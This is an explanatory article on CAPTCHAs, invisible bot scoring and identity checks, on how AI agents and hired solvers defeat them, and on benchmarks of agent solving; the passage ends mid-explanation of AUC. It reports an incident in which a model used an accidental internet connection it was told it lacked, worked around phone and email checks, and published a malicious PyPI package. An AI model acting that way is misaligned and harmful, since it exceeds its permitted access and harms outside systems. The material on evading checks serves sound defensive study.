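# Human-Verification Checks That AI Defeats, and What Replaces Them

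## What a human check assumes and how it can fail

A human-verification check is any procedure used to establish that a person, or a particular person, is behind an action. The best-known kind is the CAPTCHA, the puzzle of warped letters or street photographs that a website shows visitors before it lets them register or buy. Many older, less technical routines do the same job, such as a bank clerk asking a caller security questions or a teacher marking a take-home essay on the understanding that the student wrote it.

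Nearly all of these checks assume that genuine people can pass easily, while machines or impostors either cannot pass or cannot do so cheaply. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, calls the premise of the CAPTCHA "economic rather than cryptographic". A puzzle could be breakable as long as solving it cost software more than it cost a person. According to Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, AI erodes that assumption because AI-run accounts are getting harder to tell from people's accounts and cheaper to run in large numbers. How much damage this does depends on what a given check has to establish, which varies more than the question "are you human?" suggests.

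### Five claims

An organisation that runs a human check may want evidence for any of these:

- Some human is present. A ticket website wants a person, and not a script, to be choosing the seats.
- Each account belongs to a different human. The organisers of an online poll want one vote per person, and have no need of anyone's name.
- This is a particular person. A bank wants to know that the caller is the customer who owns the account.
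- That person agrees to this act now. A cardholder taps "approve" for one payment, of one amount, to one shop.
- That person did the work. A university wants an essay to come from the student whose name is on it.

Evidence that a human solved a check is often poor evidence that it was the human the website meant to test. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) describes a trade in which low-paid workers solve CAPTCHAs for other people's software.

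An organisation can also make the opposite mistake and collect proof of more than it needs. Some sites ask for a selfie with a driving licence when they only need to know whether the visitor is a person. Adler and colleagues object that this identifies the visitor unnecessarily, reducing privacy and leaving stored documents that thieves can steal.

A check can also confirm who someone is without showing that they agreed to the request. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US standards agency's 2025 digital identity guidelines, treats agreement as a separate property called authentication intent, which requires the user to respond explicitly to each request. A phone's front camera may capture its owner's face while the owner is doing something else, so a face match alone does not show intent, and NIST requires an extra action such as pressing a button. Even a button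 press may not show agreement. NIST no longer accepts one method in which users compare two codes and then approve, partly because attackers had sent people so many requests that someone might approve one just to make them stop.

### Four ways AI undermines a check

A human check fails most simply when a program can do the task. Software that reads and writes well enough can pass a check that requires reading a distorted word or writing a competent essay, so the check no longer distinguishes people from machines. Checks of whether a human is present and of who did the work are the most vulnerable, because both treat an ability as a sign of a person.

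Identity checks are instead vulnerable to copying. A familiar voice or face works as evidence because other people find it hard to reproduce. A deepfake, meaning synthetic audio, image or video that imitates a real person, removes that difficulty. Adler and colleagues write that AI can imitate both voices and live video, and that such imitations can defeat the selfie checks some platforms use at sign-up.

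A check can also fail even when each test is as accurate as before, because a program can make far more attempts than a person. If 99 of every 100 attempts fail, a person gives up, but a program that makes 10,000 attempts gets in about 100 times. Adler and colleagues argue that reliance on human labour had limited the scale and quality of online deception, and cheap AI removes that limit. The standard defence is to count failures. NIST tells services to disable a login method after at most 100 failed attempts in a row. It chose that limit with six-digit codes in mind, since 100 guesses at such a code have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. But failures must be counted against something, such as an account, and an attacker who can open new accounts at will can keep restarting the count.

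Sometimes, though, nobody is cheating, because an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by operating a web browser) is acting for a real person who asked it to. An assistant that books concert tickets for someone does what that person would otherwise have done by hand. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) argues that "human or bot" is the wrong question for such traffic, because there are "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans". Cloudflare runs a large network that sits in front of websites and sells tools for managing bots, so it has a stake in this framing. But the traffic figures support its argument. Rijo reports that automated programs made 57.4% of requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network in the week to 5 June 2026, and a rule against all automation would turn away a great deal of traffic that site owners want.

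Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios, described unvetted AI agents inside the accounts of US bank customers. Shrivastav (2026) writes in *US Banks Detect Unauthorised AI Agents Inside Customer Accounts* that banks struggle both to tell customers from agents and to know whether the customer consented. Even a bank that could detect software perfectly would not know whether the customer had asked for a transfer.

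Cloudflare's argument fits ordinary websites, where the owner cares about load, fraud and payment, but not polls or exams, where the point is for a human to do the task. An agent that takes an exam for a student defeats the purpose of the exam even if it follows the student's instructions faithfully.

### Error rates and rare impostors

Every check makes two kinds of mistake. The false accept rate is the share of impostors or bots that it lets through, and the false reject rate is the share of genuine people that it turns away. When a system compares a measurement with a stored one, such as a face with an earlier photograph, the operator sets a threshold for how closely the two must agree. A stricter threshold reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. NIST requires that no more than one in 10,000 impostor comparisons match, for all demographic groups, and recommends that genuine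 users fail less than 5% of the time. The limit on false accepts is much stricter because a genuine user can usually try again or log in another way.

A false accept rate depends on the kind of impostor tested. NIST's figure of one in 10,000 applies to "zero-effort" impostors, who make no attempt to resemble the victim. For deliberate fakes held up to the sensor, NIST recommends a maximum acceptance rate of 7%, which is 700 times as high. The one-in-10,000 figure is therefore a poor guide to how well a system will resist a deepfake.

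The rarity of impostors matters as much as either error rate. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 calls, 10 of them from impostors, and its check has a false accept rate of 5% and a false reject rate of 2%. The check will stop 9 or 10 impostors and about 200 honest callers, so about 95% of the callers it stops are honest.

In general, if impostors make up a share *b* of all callers, the false accept rate is *a* and the false reject rate is *r*, then

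$$\text{honest share of those stopped} = \frac{(1-b)\,r}{(1-b)\,r + b\,(1-a)}$$

Better detection of impostors barely raises the share of stopped callers who are impostors. With a false accept rate of zero, the bank would stop all 10 impostors and the same 200 honest callers. A lower false reject rate helps more, but it has to fall to about 0.1%, a twentieth of the original, before even half of the stopped callers are impostors. Overlooking how few callers are impostors is the base-rate fallacy, which the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied to network intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had false alarm rates of around one in a hundred, with rare exceptions near one in a thousand.

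AI can change these numbers in two ways. If cloned voices raise the false accept rate from 5% to 50%, the bank still inconveniences 200 honest callers but catches only 5 impostors. If fake calls instead become so cheap that 1,000 of the 10,000 calls come from impostors, and the error rates stay the same, the check stops 950 impostors and 180 honest callers. A stopped caller is then probably a fraud, so staff have better reason to trust the alarm. But 50 impostors get through in those 10,000 calls, up from an average of one in every 20,000.

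### What a success costs the attacker

Error rates leave out whether anyone finds the attack worth making. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, and each success costs *c*/*p*. The check deters only while *c*/*p* exceeds what a success is worth. Take an account that an attacker can sell for $5:

| Situation | Cost of an attempt (*c*) | Chance of success (*p*) | Cost of a success (*c*/*p*) | Does it pay at $5? |
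|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $0.10 | 1% | $10 | No |
| AI gets good at the task | $0.10 | 50% | $0.20 | Yes |
| AI only makes attempts cheaper | $0.001 | 1% | $0.10 | Yes |

The failure in the last row is easy to miss. The check no longer deters anyone, but it is as accurate as before, so testing its accuracy would not reveal the problem.

*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical model of attackers and defenders, reaches the same condition from the defender's side. In the model, attacks on a defended target become unprofitable once the chance of blocking one exceeds 1 − *c*/*V*, where *c* is the cost of an attempt and *V* is the value of a success. For the $5 account, the defender has to block 98% of attempts if each costs ten cents, and 99.98% if each costs a tenth of a cent. Few tests of human ability could block that many without also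 turning away large numbers of people.

Motoyama and colleagues argued that a check can be worth having even if software or hired labour can pass it. In 2010, solving CAPTCHAs cost as little as $1 per thousand, or a tenth of a cent each. An earlier study of pharmaceutical spam had estimated revenue of about $0.00001 per message. At those rates, a spammer who paid to get past the CAPTCHA on a new email account had to send about 100 messages to break even. If the email provider closed the account sooner, the spammer lost money despite passing the check.

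A partly broken check can therefore delay abuse long enough for a site to use a better one. Stronger defences, such as a code by text message, cost the site more and annoy honest users more, so the site can hold them back until an account nears the point where abuse would become profitable. Motoyama and colleagues cautioned against relying too heavily on their numbers, since the revenue estimate came from a single study of a different way of sending spam. The argument does not depend on the exact figures, but it requires some other defence behind the puzzle. It also weakens as *c* falls. If solving costs a hundredth as much, the provider has to catch the spammer by the first message.

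The formula describes attackers who want profit and do not care whom they hit. Someone who wants one particular person's account, or a single large payment from one company, may value success so highly that no realistic *c*/*p* deters them. Honest users also bear *c*, in time and irritation. Once a puzzle takes more effort for a person than for a program, it mainly burdens the people it is meant to let in.

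### One party posing as many

Counting attempts, limiting purchases and holding a poll all assume that different accounts belong to different people. In a Sybil attack, one party breaks this assumption by running many accounts. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper from Microsoft Research, analyzed the problem formally. It dealt with computer networks that store the same data with several members in case one is dishonest, a precaution that fails if those members are all the same party.

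Douceur's reasoning also applies to people. Without a trusted authority to vouch for them, strangers can directly show that they are distinct only by doing something one party could not do alone. So the tester sets a task that uses up a scarce resource, such as computing power. An attacker with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as 1,000 participants. If the tester does not test everyone at the same moment, the attacker can reuse the same resource to pass any number of times. Asking accepted members to vouch for new ones does not solve this, because a large enough group of false members can vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that without a central authority such attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions, such as everyone having nearly equal resources.

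Checks on people relied on the scarcity of human attention, which is spread unusually evenly because nobody has 1,000 times as many waking hours as anybody else. Hired solvers had already weakened this limit, and AI agents remove it for any task they can perform. The obvious substitutes are not scarce enough. Adler and colleagues point out that one person can hold many phone numbers, email addresses and even hardware security keys. Douceur's remaining option is an authority that vouches for each person once. Personhood credentials are based on this idea, and they show that their holder is a real and usually a distinct person without revealing who.

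Vouching online requires a statement that nobody can forge, and a digital signature provides one. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The signer's software computes the signature from the message and the secret key, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the message. Changing a single character of the message makes the check fail. OpenAI and Google, for instance, sign requests that come from their platforms, so a website can confirm where a visiting program comes from. The method depends on a mathematical problem that has to stay hard for both people and machines, rather than on a human ability. A valid signature shows that someone or something used the key, but not that a person was there or that the key's owner agreed.

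## CAPTCHA puzzles

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In 2003 the computer scientist Luis von Ahn and three colleagues formalized the idea in *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security*. They proposed building the test on a problem that AI researchers had tried and failed to solve, much as cryptographers build ciphers on arithmetic that nobody knows how to do quickly. Websites could use the test to tell people from programs until someone wrote a program that passed it, and that program would also solve the AI problem.

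### Using an unsolved problem as a lock

The definition starts with an AI problem *P*, which is a set of questions with known answers and a way of drawing one at random. A program (δ, τ)-solves *P* if it answers a random question correctly with probability at least δ, in time at most τ. The problem counts as hard if no existing program does this and AI researchers agree that such a program would be difficult to find. A test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if at least a share α of people pass it with probability above β, and if for every program *B*

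$$\Pr[B \text{ passes}] > \eta \;\Longrightarrow\; B \text{ yields a } (\delta,\tau)\text{-solution of } P$$

People almost always solve a good CAPTCHA, and programs almost never do. Von Ahn and colleagues pointed out that a small gap between the two success rates is enough in principle, because a site can give a visitor many puzzles in a row and count the correct answers.

"Hard" in this definition reflects opinion at a particular date, so a puzzle protects a site only until AI improves enough to solve it. The 2003 paper treated this as a benefit, which it is for AI research, but a site that relied on the puzzle loses its check.

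The "public" in CAPTCHA's full name refers to its code and data. Von Ahn and colleagues wanted these to be open, with only the random choices secret, so that nobody could beat the test by discovering a trick. Commercial CAPTCHA makers mostly keep their systems private, so a program may fail one because of an undisclosed rule rather than a hard problem.

### From warped words to sliders

The first widely used puzzles showed a distorted word against a cluttered background. Their designers relied on programs being unable to separate overlapping letters and then recognise them. Programs overcame part of this difficulty almost immediately. In 2003 Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik, at Berkeley, published a program that read 92% of the words in a puzzle Yahoo had been using. About ten years later a Google team led by Ian Goodfellow reached 99.8% on the hardest text puzzles of reCAPTCHA, Google's own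 CAPTCHA service. The team had built its system to read house numbers in Street View photographs, so in this case AI research gained the useful by-product that von Ahn and colleagues had predicted.

Image grids came next, with instructions such as "select all squares with buses". Designers expected that programs could not recognise everyday objects in poor photographs taken from odd angles. When that ability also became common, CAPTCHA makers moved to interactive puzzles, in which the visitor drags a slider, fits a jigsaw piece or clicks icons in a stated order. To solve these, software must identify what is needed, act on it and correct the action, all within one small window.

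By 2023 people had lost their lead on the older types. For *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Andrew Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds then in use, and set the results beside the best published figures for software:

| Puzzle | People: time | People: accuracy | Software: time | Software: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 s | 50–84% | under 1 s | 99.8% |
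| reCAPTCHA image grid | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| hCaptcha image grid | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |

The software figures came from other researchers' papers, some of them years old, so people and software were not tested on the same puzzles. But for distorted text, the gap is so wide that differences in set-up are very unlikely to reverse it.

CAPTCHA makers could still defeat those programs by switching puzzle types, which was easy to do, because each program handled only one type. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, presented by Teoh, Lin and colleagues in August 2025, tested this defense with Halligan, a solver built on a general-purpose model that reads images and text. Without any adaptation to particular puzzles, Halligan solved 60.7% of 2,600 challenges of 26 types. Over 30 days of live use, it solved an average of 70.6% of the unfamiliar challenges it met. A check that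 lets through 60% of a program's attempts is too weak for the $5 account in the previous section, where attempts cost ten cents each and the check had to stop 98% of them.

### Checking how the visitor solved it

Halligan's results are counts of right answers. Song, Su and colleagues (2026) also asked whether AI agents reach those answers the way a person would. Their June 2026 benchmark, *HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"), has ten families of puzzle. Some test recognition, such as copying out text or clicking icons in order. Others require precise placement (sliders, jigsaw pieces, a missing patch of a picture), restoring a scrambled board, or some reasoning, as in arithmetic puzzles and choosing images by category. Eight models worked through the puzzles by looking at a rendered page, clicking or dragging, and looking again.

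On clean pages, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.0% of the puzzles, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 73.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 70.0%. The three weakest models solved between 9% and 20%. Four of the eight models solved every text puzzle. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each solved 98% of the puzzles that involve selecting images by category, a format descended from the grid where users pick out buses. Clicking icons in the right order was harder for all five leading models, and Opus 4.6 solved only 55.5% of those puzzles.

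Song and colleagues then made the conditions more realistic in three different ways:

| Condition | What changes | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean page | Nothing but the puzzle | 90.0% |
| Cluttered page | Irrelevant or deceptive content surrounds the puzzle | 79.2% |
| Harder variant | Same type of puzzle, with more ambiguity or finer precision | 62.0% |
| Process check | The record of the solving must also look valid | 23.8% |

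In the last condition a right answer is necessary but no longer sufficient. The benchmark records what the agent did on the page, and a set of rules for each puzzle family marks that record valid or invalid:

$$\text{success} = [\text{answer correct}] \times [\text{record valid}]$$

The rules cover whether the agent really interacted with the page, whether its clicks and drags look plausibly human, whether it kept repeating the same mistake, and whether each change to the puzzle was a legal move. If Opus 4.6 got as many answers right here as on clean pages, the process check rejected about three in four of its correct solutions.

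That estimate is rough because the four conditions do not cover the same puzzles. All ten families have a clean and a cluttered version, but the harder variants and the process check together cover only 13 of the 20 possible combinations of family and condition. Some of the fall from 90.0% to 23.8% may therefore be due to which families remained.

Von Ahn and colleagues wanted tests that rested on recognised unsolved problems, but the process check relies on the difficulty of moving a pointer like a human hand, which is not one of them. Song and colleagues tested general-purpose models, so 23.8% reflects their default behaviour and is not an upper limit for software designed to pass the check. HLL also does not reproduce the full bot detection that commercial services run. The low score is good evidence that in mid-2026 the way a puzzle was solved distinguished agents from people better than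 the answer did, but weak evidence that this will last.

### How long a new puzzle type lasts

CAPTCHA makers can also return to the original plan of finding a new ability that machines lack. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 20 November 2026) tries this with spatial reasoning, using 125 puzzles in five groups of 25. Depending on the puzzle, the player identifies a relation in a three-dimensional scene, imagines an object after it rotates or folds, moves things and reacts to the result (getting a sofa round the corner of a corridor, for instance), plans several steps ahead, or follows objects through a series of frames. Every puzzle is a program that can produce endless new versions, and the set includes only puzzles that random clicking almost never solved.

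People solved 94.1% of the puzzles, taking 33.1 seconds on average. The best of 16 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 74.1%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon at 57.9%. Kimi K3, the best open-weight model, solved 32.0%. Astra did worst, at 52.0%, on puzzles that required following events over time. Most failures by the strongest models began when the model misread the screenshot, even when the screenshot showed the result of its own last move. The open-weight models rarely corrected an early mistake through reasoning and tended to invent evidence for it.

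By von Ahn and colleagues' argument, a site could widen the 20-point gap between people and Astra by setting several puzzles in a row. If each puzzle is an independent draw, Astra passes *k* in a row with probability 0.741<sup>*k*</sup> and a person with probability 0.941<sup>*k*</sup>. With three puzzles, Astra passes 41% of the time and people 83%. To stop 98% of Astra's attempts, a site would need 14 puzzles, which would take a visitor nearly eight minutes, and only about 43% of people would get them all right. Allowing a mistake or two would let more people through but require an even longer series. An attacker would also have to spend more on a series than on one puzzle, so a real site could use somewhat fewer than 14, but probably still more than people would accept to open an account.

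Repeating the same type of puzzle helps less than it would if each attempt were independent, because Astra tends either to have mastered a type or not. When Ding and colleagues gave it three versions of each puzzle, it solved all three in 58.4% of cases, compared with the 41% that independence would predict.

A new type of CAPTCHA does defeat specialised software. One of the 16 models was an agent that another team had trained on conventional CAPTCHAs, and it solved 1.6% of the spatial ones. None of the five models designed specifically for operating computers exceeded 3.5%. But developers can train models on the new puzzles. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 55,000 correct solutions generated by their own puzzle programs. Its success rate rose from 1.6% (2.4% in their full results) to 33.1%, slightly above that of the much larger Kimi K3. The test puzzles used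 new layouts and images but came from the same 125 programs, so most of this gain is skill at familiar types. Some of it carried over, since the model also improved on all seven other benchmarks they tried, which included other CAPTCHAs and real indoor videos.

The result is a problem for CAPTCHA makers because puzzles that must be fresh for every visitor have to be generated by a program, and that program can also generate unlimited practice material. But AI could also help makers release new types of puzzle much faster than when CAPTCHAs used distorted text. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code for the TuringSpace puzzles, and people then played each one to confirm that it was easy and unambiguous.

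How long a type of puzzle remains useful therefore depends on what it has to stop. Text puzzles stayed in wide use for more than ten years, although researchers broke some of them in the first year. One model could solve three quarters of the spatial puzzles on the day they were published, so they may no longer work against the best general models. They might stop cheap software for some months, until someone has a reason to train software to solve them. That reason will come sooner if the puzzles protect something valuable.

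### A capable model gets stuck

A story that circulated in September 2026 seemed to contradict all this. It came from an accident that Anthropic first described on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, was trying to break into a fictional firm as a security exercise. It had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The model decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from, which required an account.

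In September, Anthropic released the full transcript, which runs to more than 1,000 pages, with a longer assessment. *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs* (Dellinger, 2026) reported that the data scientist Colin Fraser had found the model struggling with a CAPTCHA in the transcript. The puzzle asked for the one shape that did not match the others. According to a passage from Dellinger's article quoted in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026), the model repeatedly went over the same images and questioned each conclusion until the challenge expired and it had to start over. It also did not detect that the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window, and it wrote that the test might be "broken by design".

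Fraser's find is one run of one model, so it cannot give a failure rate. It also spread because it was funny, and people rarely share transcripts of a model ticking the right box. Schneier cited it alongside unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra had finished all 48 levels of a browser game made of mock CAPTCHAs, and concluded, "It's hard to know what to believe right now."

The controlled tests make the episode less surprising. Losing track of a window and running out of time are failures in operating the page, which is where HLL found agents weakest. The endless second-guessing also resembles a case in *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (Pogorelec, 2026), in which an AI solver overruled a correct answer that a simple script had produced in 0.006 seconds. The solver lost 20 points as a result, while weaker models followed their instructions.

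Mythos 5 eventually got its PyPI account and published the package, which 15 outside systems installed before PyPI took it down. According to Anthropic's timeline, the model spent about 215 of the run's 1,881 actions looking for an email provider that would get it onto PyPI, and about 260 more looking for a phone number, including a brief attempt to raise money to pay for one. Requiring a phone number, which was hard for the model to get, delayed it at least as visibly as the puzzle did. The requirement failed to stop the model because it eventually found an email provider that didn't ask for a number.

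The bot protection on PyPI's registration page unintentionally gave the model evidence that it was not in a simulation. The model remarked that the protection "smells like the REAL internet", one of the very few times it read the evidence correctly, but one step later it decided that it was in a simulation after all.

### Hired solvers

People will solve CAPTCHAs for money, so an attacker could pay to get past even a puzzle that no software could solve. Motoyama and colleagues documented this trade in 2010, and it still exists. Teoh and colleagues obtained their 30 days of live challenges by placing Halligan inside such services, which the industry calls CAPTCHA farms.

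Attackers can hire people to solve puzzles, so no puzzle can cost them more than that labour does. A solver who earns $2 an hour and takes 33.1 seconds per puzzle, the TuringSpace average, completes about 109 puzzles an hour, at a little under two cents each. A site can raise that price only by making the puzzle slower for people, which delays honest visitors by the same amount.

### What puzzles cost the people who pass

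Ordinary users spend most of the time that goes into solving CAPTCHAs. In 2021 Cloudflare estimated that a CAPTCHA took 32 seconds on average and that people worldwide spent about 500 years on them every day. The daily total relied on a guess that a typical user sees one every ten days, and Cloudflare was promoting an alternative at the time. But the 32-second average is consistent with the times for the slower puzzles in Searles and colleagues' study.

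CAPTCHAs are harder for some people than for others. Elie Bursztein and colleagues at Stanford had people solve more than 318,000 puzzles from 21 schemes for their 2010 paper *How Good Are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?* Non-native English speakers were slower, and they made more mistakes on schemes based on English. Visual puzzles took 9.8 seconds on average, while the audio versions, which sites offer mainly for blind visitors, took 28.4 seconds. Three people given the same puzzle all agreed on the answer 71% of the time for visual puzzles but only 31% of the time for audio ones. In 2009 Jeffrey Bigham and Anna Cavender tested more than 150 people and found audio CAPTCHAs harder and slower than visual ones for both blind and sighted people. Someone who can neither see the picture nor hear the clip may be unable to pass either version.

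Offering an audio version also makes a CAPTCHA less secure, because a program can attempt whichever version is easier. The site has to keep both versions hard for software, and speech recognition has improved along with image recognition.

Version 2.2 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2023, bars sites from making people pass a test of memory, transcription or puzzle-solving to log in, unless the site offers another way or some help. At the level most organisations aim for, the rule exempts object recognition. A login page can therefore still ask people to pick out the buses in a grid of images, but a distorted word or a spatial puzzle needs an alternative. Software already recognises buses, and the puzzles it still has trouble with are the ones the guidelines discourage. The rule does not cover steps such as opening a new account,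 where sites use CAPTCHAs most heavily.

### The makers' defence

hCaptcha, one of the largest CAPTCHA companies, replied to its critics in a February 2026 post on its own site. Its argument is that puzzles still raise attackers' costs. The company sells puzzles, but the argument is sound as far as it goes, and pass rates such as those in HLL and TuringSpace cannot refute it. An agent that looks at a page, reasons about it, drags a piece and looks again uses computing time at every step. A model that passes three times in four could still cost more per pass than the pass is worth, and Mythos 5's hours of effort are an extreme example.

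Hired solvers cost around two cents a pass, so a puzzle can deter only abuse that earns less than that each time, such as copying a single web page or posting one spam comment. It gives almost no protection to an account that sells for $5 or a concert ticket that resells at a profit of $50. If software becomes cheaper than hired solvers, a puzzle will deter even less abuse, but visitors will still spend half a minute on it.

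A site can reduce the burden on visitors by showing puzzles to fewer of them. Many sites now show a puzzle only when a visitor looks suspicious, and most visitors never see one. A scoring system flags suspicious visitors based on their browser and behaviour, and that decision then matters more than the puzzle.

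## Invisible scoring of browsers and behaviour

The scoring systems that determine who sees a puzzle can also replace the puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, the most common of them, rates each visit in the background without showing a puzzle, and the site decides what to do with the rating.

### From signals to a score

On a login page that uses reCAPTCHA v3, the process goes like this:

1. The page loads a script from Google, which collects signals about the visitor and the browser.
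2. Google combines the signals by a method it keeps secret and gives the browser a token, a short code that stands for this visit.
3. When the visitor submits the form, the browser passes the token to the site, and the site's server sends it to Google.
4. Google returns a score between 0.0 and 1.0. A higher score means the visit looks more like a person's.
5. The site compares the score with a threshold, which is 0.5 by default. Someone who scores lower may get a puzzle, a code by text message or a refusal.

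Scoring systems draw on four main kinds of signal, and genuine people can look odd on any of them:

| Signal | What it can reveal | Genuine people who may look odd |
|---|---|---|
| Browser and device | Traces left by automation software | Users of rare browsers or privacy extensions |
| Network address | Links to earlier abuse | People who share an address with many others |
| Account and browsing history | Whether this looks like an established user | People who clear their cookies or have no account |
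| Movement, typing and scrolling | Unnaturally regular or precise input | People who use dictation or a screen reader |

Turnstile, Cloudflare's rival service, runs background checks on the browser and gives the site a pass or a fail. According to the United Nations University, some of those checks are proof-of-work puzzles, which require the visitor's computer to finish a calculation. One person barely notices this, but the work adds up for a program making a million attempts. Proof of work increases the computing needed for each attempt but doesn't show that a person is present.

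These services judge a visitor at one moment, but Cloudflare has moved towards judging the whole visit. In July, Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026) announced Precursor, a script that updates a visitor's score as they move around a site and can withdraw an earlier pass. The script records mouse movement, scrolling, typing rhythm, clipboard use and how long the page stays visible, according to a press release reprinted as KBI.Media's *Cloudflare Introduces Precursor; One-Click Behavioral Defense Against Modern Bots*. Cloudflare's servers then look for contradictions, such as pointer activity on a page that isn't visible.

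### Where to set the threshold

A strict threshold stops more bots and more people, so the right setting depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a share *q* of the visitors with a certain score are bots. Admitting a bot costs the site *L* on average, and stopping a person costs it *F* in lost business and annoyance. Stopping everyone with that score pays off when *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*F*, or

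$$q > \frac{F}{F+L}$$

If a bot signing up for a newsletter costs the site one cent and a lost subscriber costs it one dollar, the site should stop only visitors who are more than 99% likely to be bots. If a fraudulent login costs a bank $500 and an annoyed customer costs it $5, the bank should act on anyone with more than about a 1% chance of being a bot. The same visitor with the same score can therefore get into one site and not another. A milder response lowers *F*, the cost of wrongly acting on a real person, so it makes sense to ask low scorers for a text-message code before refusing them.

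In practice a site does not know *q*. A score of 0.3 does not necessarily mean a 30% chance of being human, so the site has to check how visitors with that score later behaved. Those records identify only the bots that someone caught. Fortune (2026) pointed out that bot detection counts only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known signature. Well-disguised agents are therefore recorded as people, and a site that sets its threshold from those records will tend to make it too lenient.

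### What the score depends on

In *Broken Gates*, a Florida International University study, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) looked for the four main bot-checking services on the landing pages of 350,174 popular sites. They found at least one on 35,786 pages, about one in ten. reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors in the background, made up 67% of these, the puzzle-based reCAPTCHA v2 25%, Turnstile 5% and hCaptcha 3%. The true share of sites must be higher, because sites usually put these checks on sign-up and login pages, which the researchers did not crawl. The 67% is probably too high for the same reason, since background scoring can run on any page while puzzles usually appear on forms.

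The team then built its own test sites, each with a different defence, and tested seven paid solving services on them, with 100 attempts for each pairing of service and defence. The services solved the puzzles every time, except that one of the two that attempted the hardest puzzles succeeded only 58% of the time. Turnstile has no puzzle, and the six services that offered to pass it did so every time. Against reCAPTCHA v3, the services succeeded 23% of the time on average. Three never passed, and the best passed 63% of the time.

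Ousat and colleagues think the difference lies in what the token represents. A hired solver works on a separate computer and sends back a token. If the token only shows that someone solved a puzzle, it does not matter who solved it. But a reCAPTCHA v3 token carries a score for the session that produced it, and the solver's session has little history for Google to trust.

The services charged at most half a cent per solve, so even with 77% of paid attempts stopped, a pass cost about two cents on average. That price would not protect the $5 account from the earlier example unless the site also limited failed attempts.

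AI agents posed a different problem because they operate the browser that Google is scoring. When the researchers gave the same agent the same task through different browsers and accounts, reCAPTCHA v3's verdict depended on the history of the browser and account. Agents whose clicks and typing were plainly mechanical got the same verdicts as agents whose input looked much more like a person's. Turnstile's verdicts depended less on history and more on how the software controlled the browser. Replacing the language model inside an agent changed how often it completed the login, but not whether reCAPTCHA v3 accepted it. One commercial agent declined to fill in the login forms, which the researchers attributed to its safety policy.

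This kind of trust also carried over between agents and between several of the defences. An attacker therefore has to acquire it only once, while a puzzle takes work at every attempt. Ousat and colleagues think better tuning cannot solve the underlying problem, because a signal that spares ordinary people effort must be something they have, and an attacker can usually get it too. They recommend tying trust to something hard to transfer, for example through attestation, in which a device signs a statement about itself.

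The verdicts were nearly all-or-nothing across the 20 attempts in each experiment, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The results may not hold elsewhere, because the team tested only desktop Chrome on its own lightly used sites and Google can change its scoring at any time. The team also tested no real people, so the study cannot show how many genuine visitors without a long history get the same low scores.

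### Whether behaviour gives software away

reCAPTCHA v3 gave little weight to behaviour in those tests, but behaviour may still contain useful evidence. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained detectors on recordings of mouse movement, clicks and scrolling. Three of the four detectors that could answer only "human" or "bot" passed between 30% and 39% of AI agents as human. When the team added a third answer, "agent", detectors caught every agent, even when the recordings disguised its pointer movements with real human ones. A three-way answer would also let a shop treat a customer's assistant differently from a scraper.

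This perfect score calls for some caution. The human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents were filling in forms, reading Wikipedia and dragging objects, so the detector could partly have learned to tell the tasks apart. All the agent sessions also came from one model family using one automation tool. The researchers traced the telltale signal to the tool, not to the model's reasoning, and such a signal can disappear when the tool changes.

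Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, looked for differences that come from how people think. Their "Process Turing Test" has 30 tasks, mostly classics of cognitive psychology, each taking under a minute. People have well-documented habits on such tasks. For example, they remember the first and last items of a list better than the middle, and they tend to repeat a choice that has just been rewarded. The researchers analysed 97 people and 150 runs by AI agents, 50 each from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each task, they trained one classifier on measures of how the participant did it and another on the result alone.

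They compared the classifiers by AUC, the "area under the curve". The curve shows how many agents a classifier catches for each share of people it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it has a simple meaning. Pick one agent run and one person at random, and let *S* be the classifier's score for how agent-like each looks. Then

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr(S_{\text{agent}} > S_{\text{person}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S_{\text{agent}} = S_{\text{person}})$$

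A classifier that guesses gets 0.5, and one that always ranks the agent higher gets 1.

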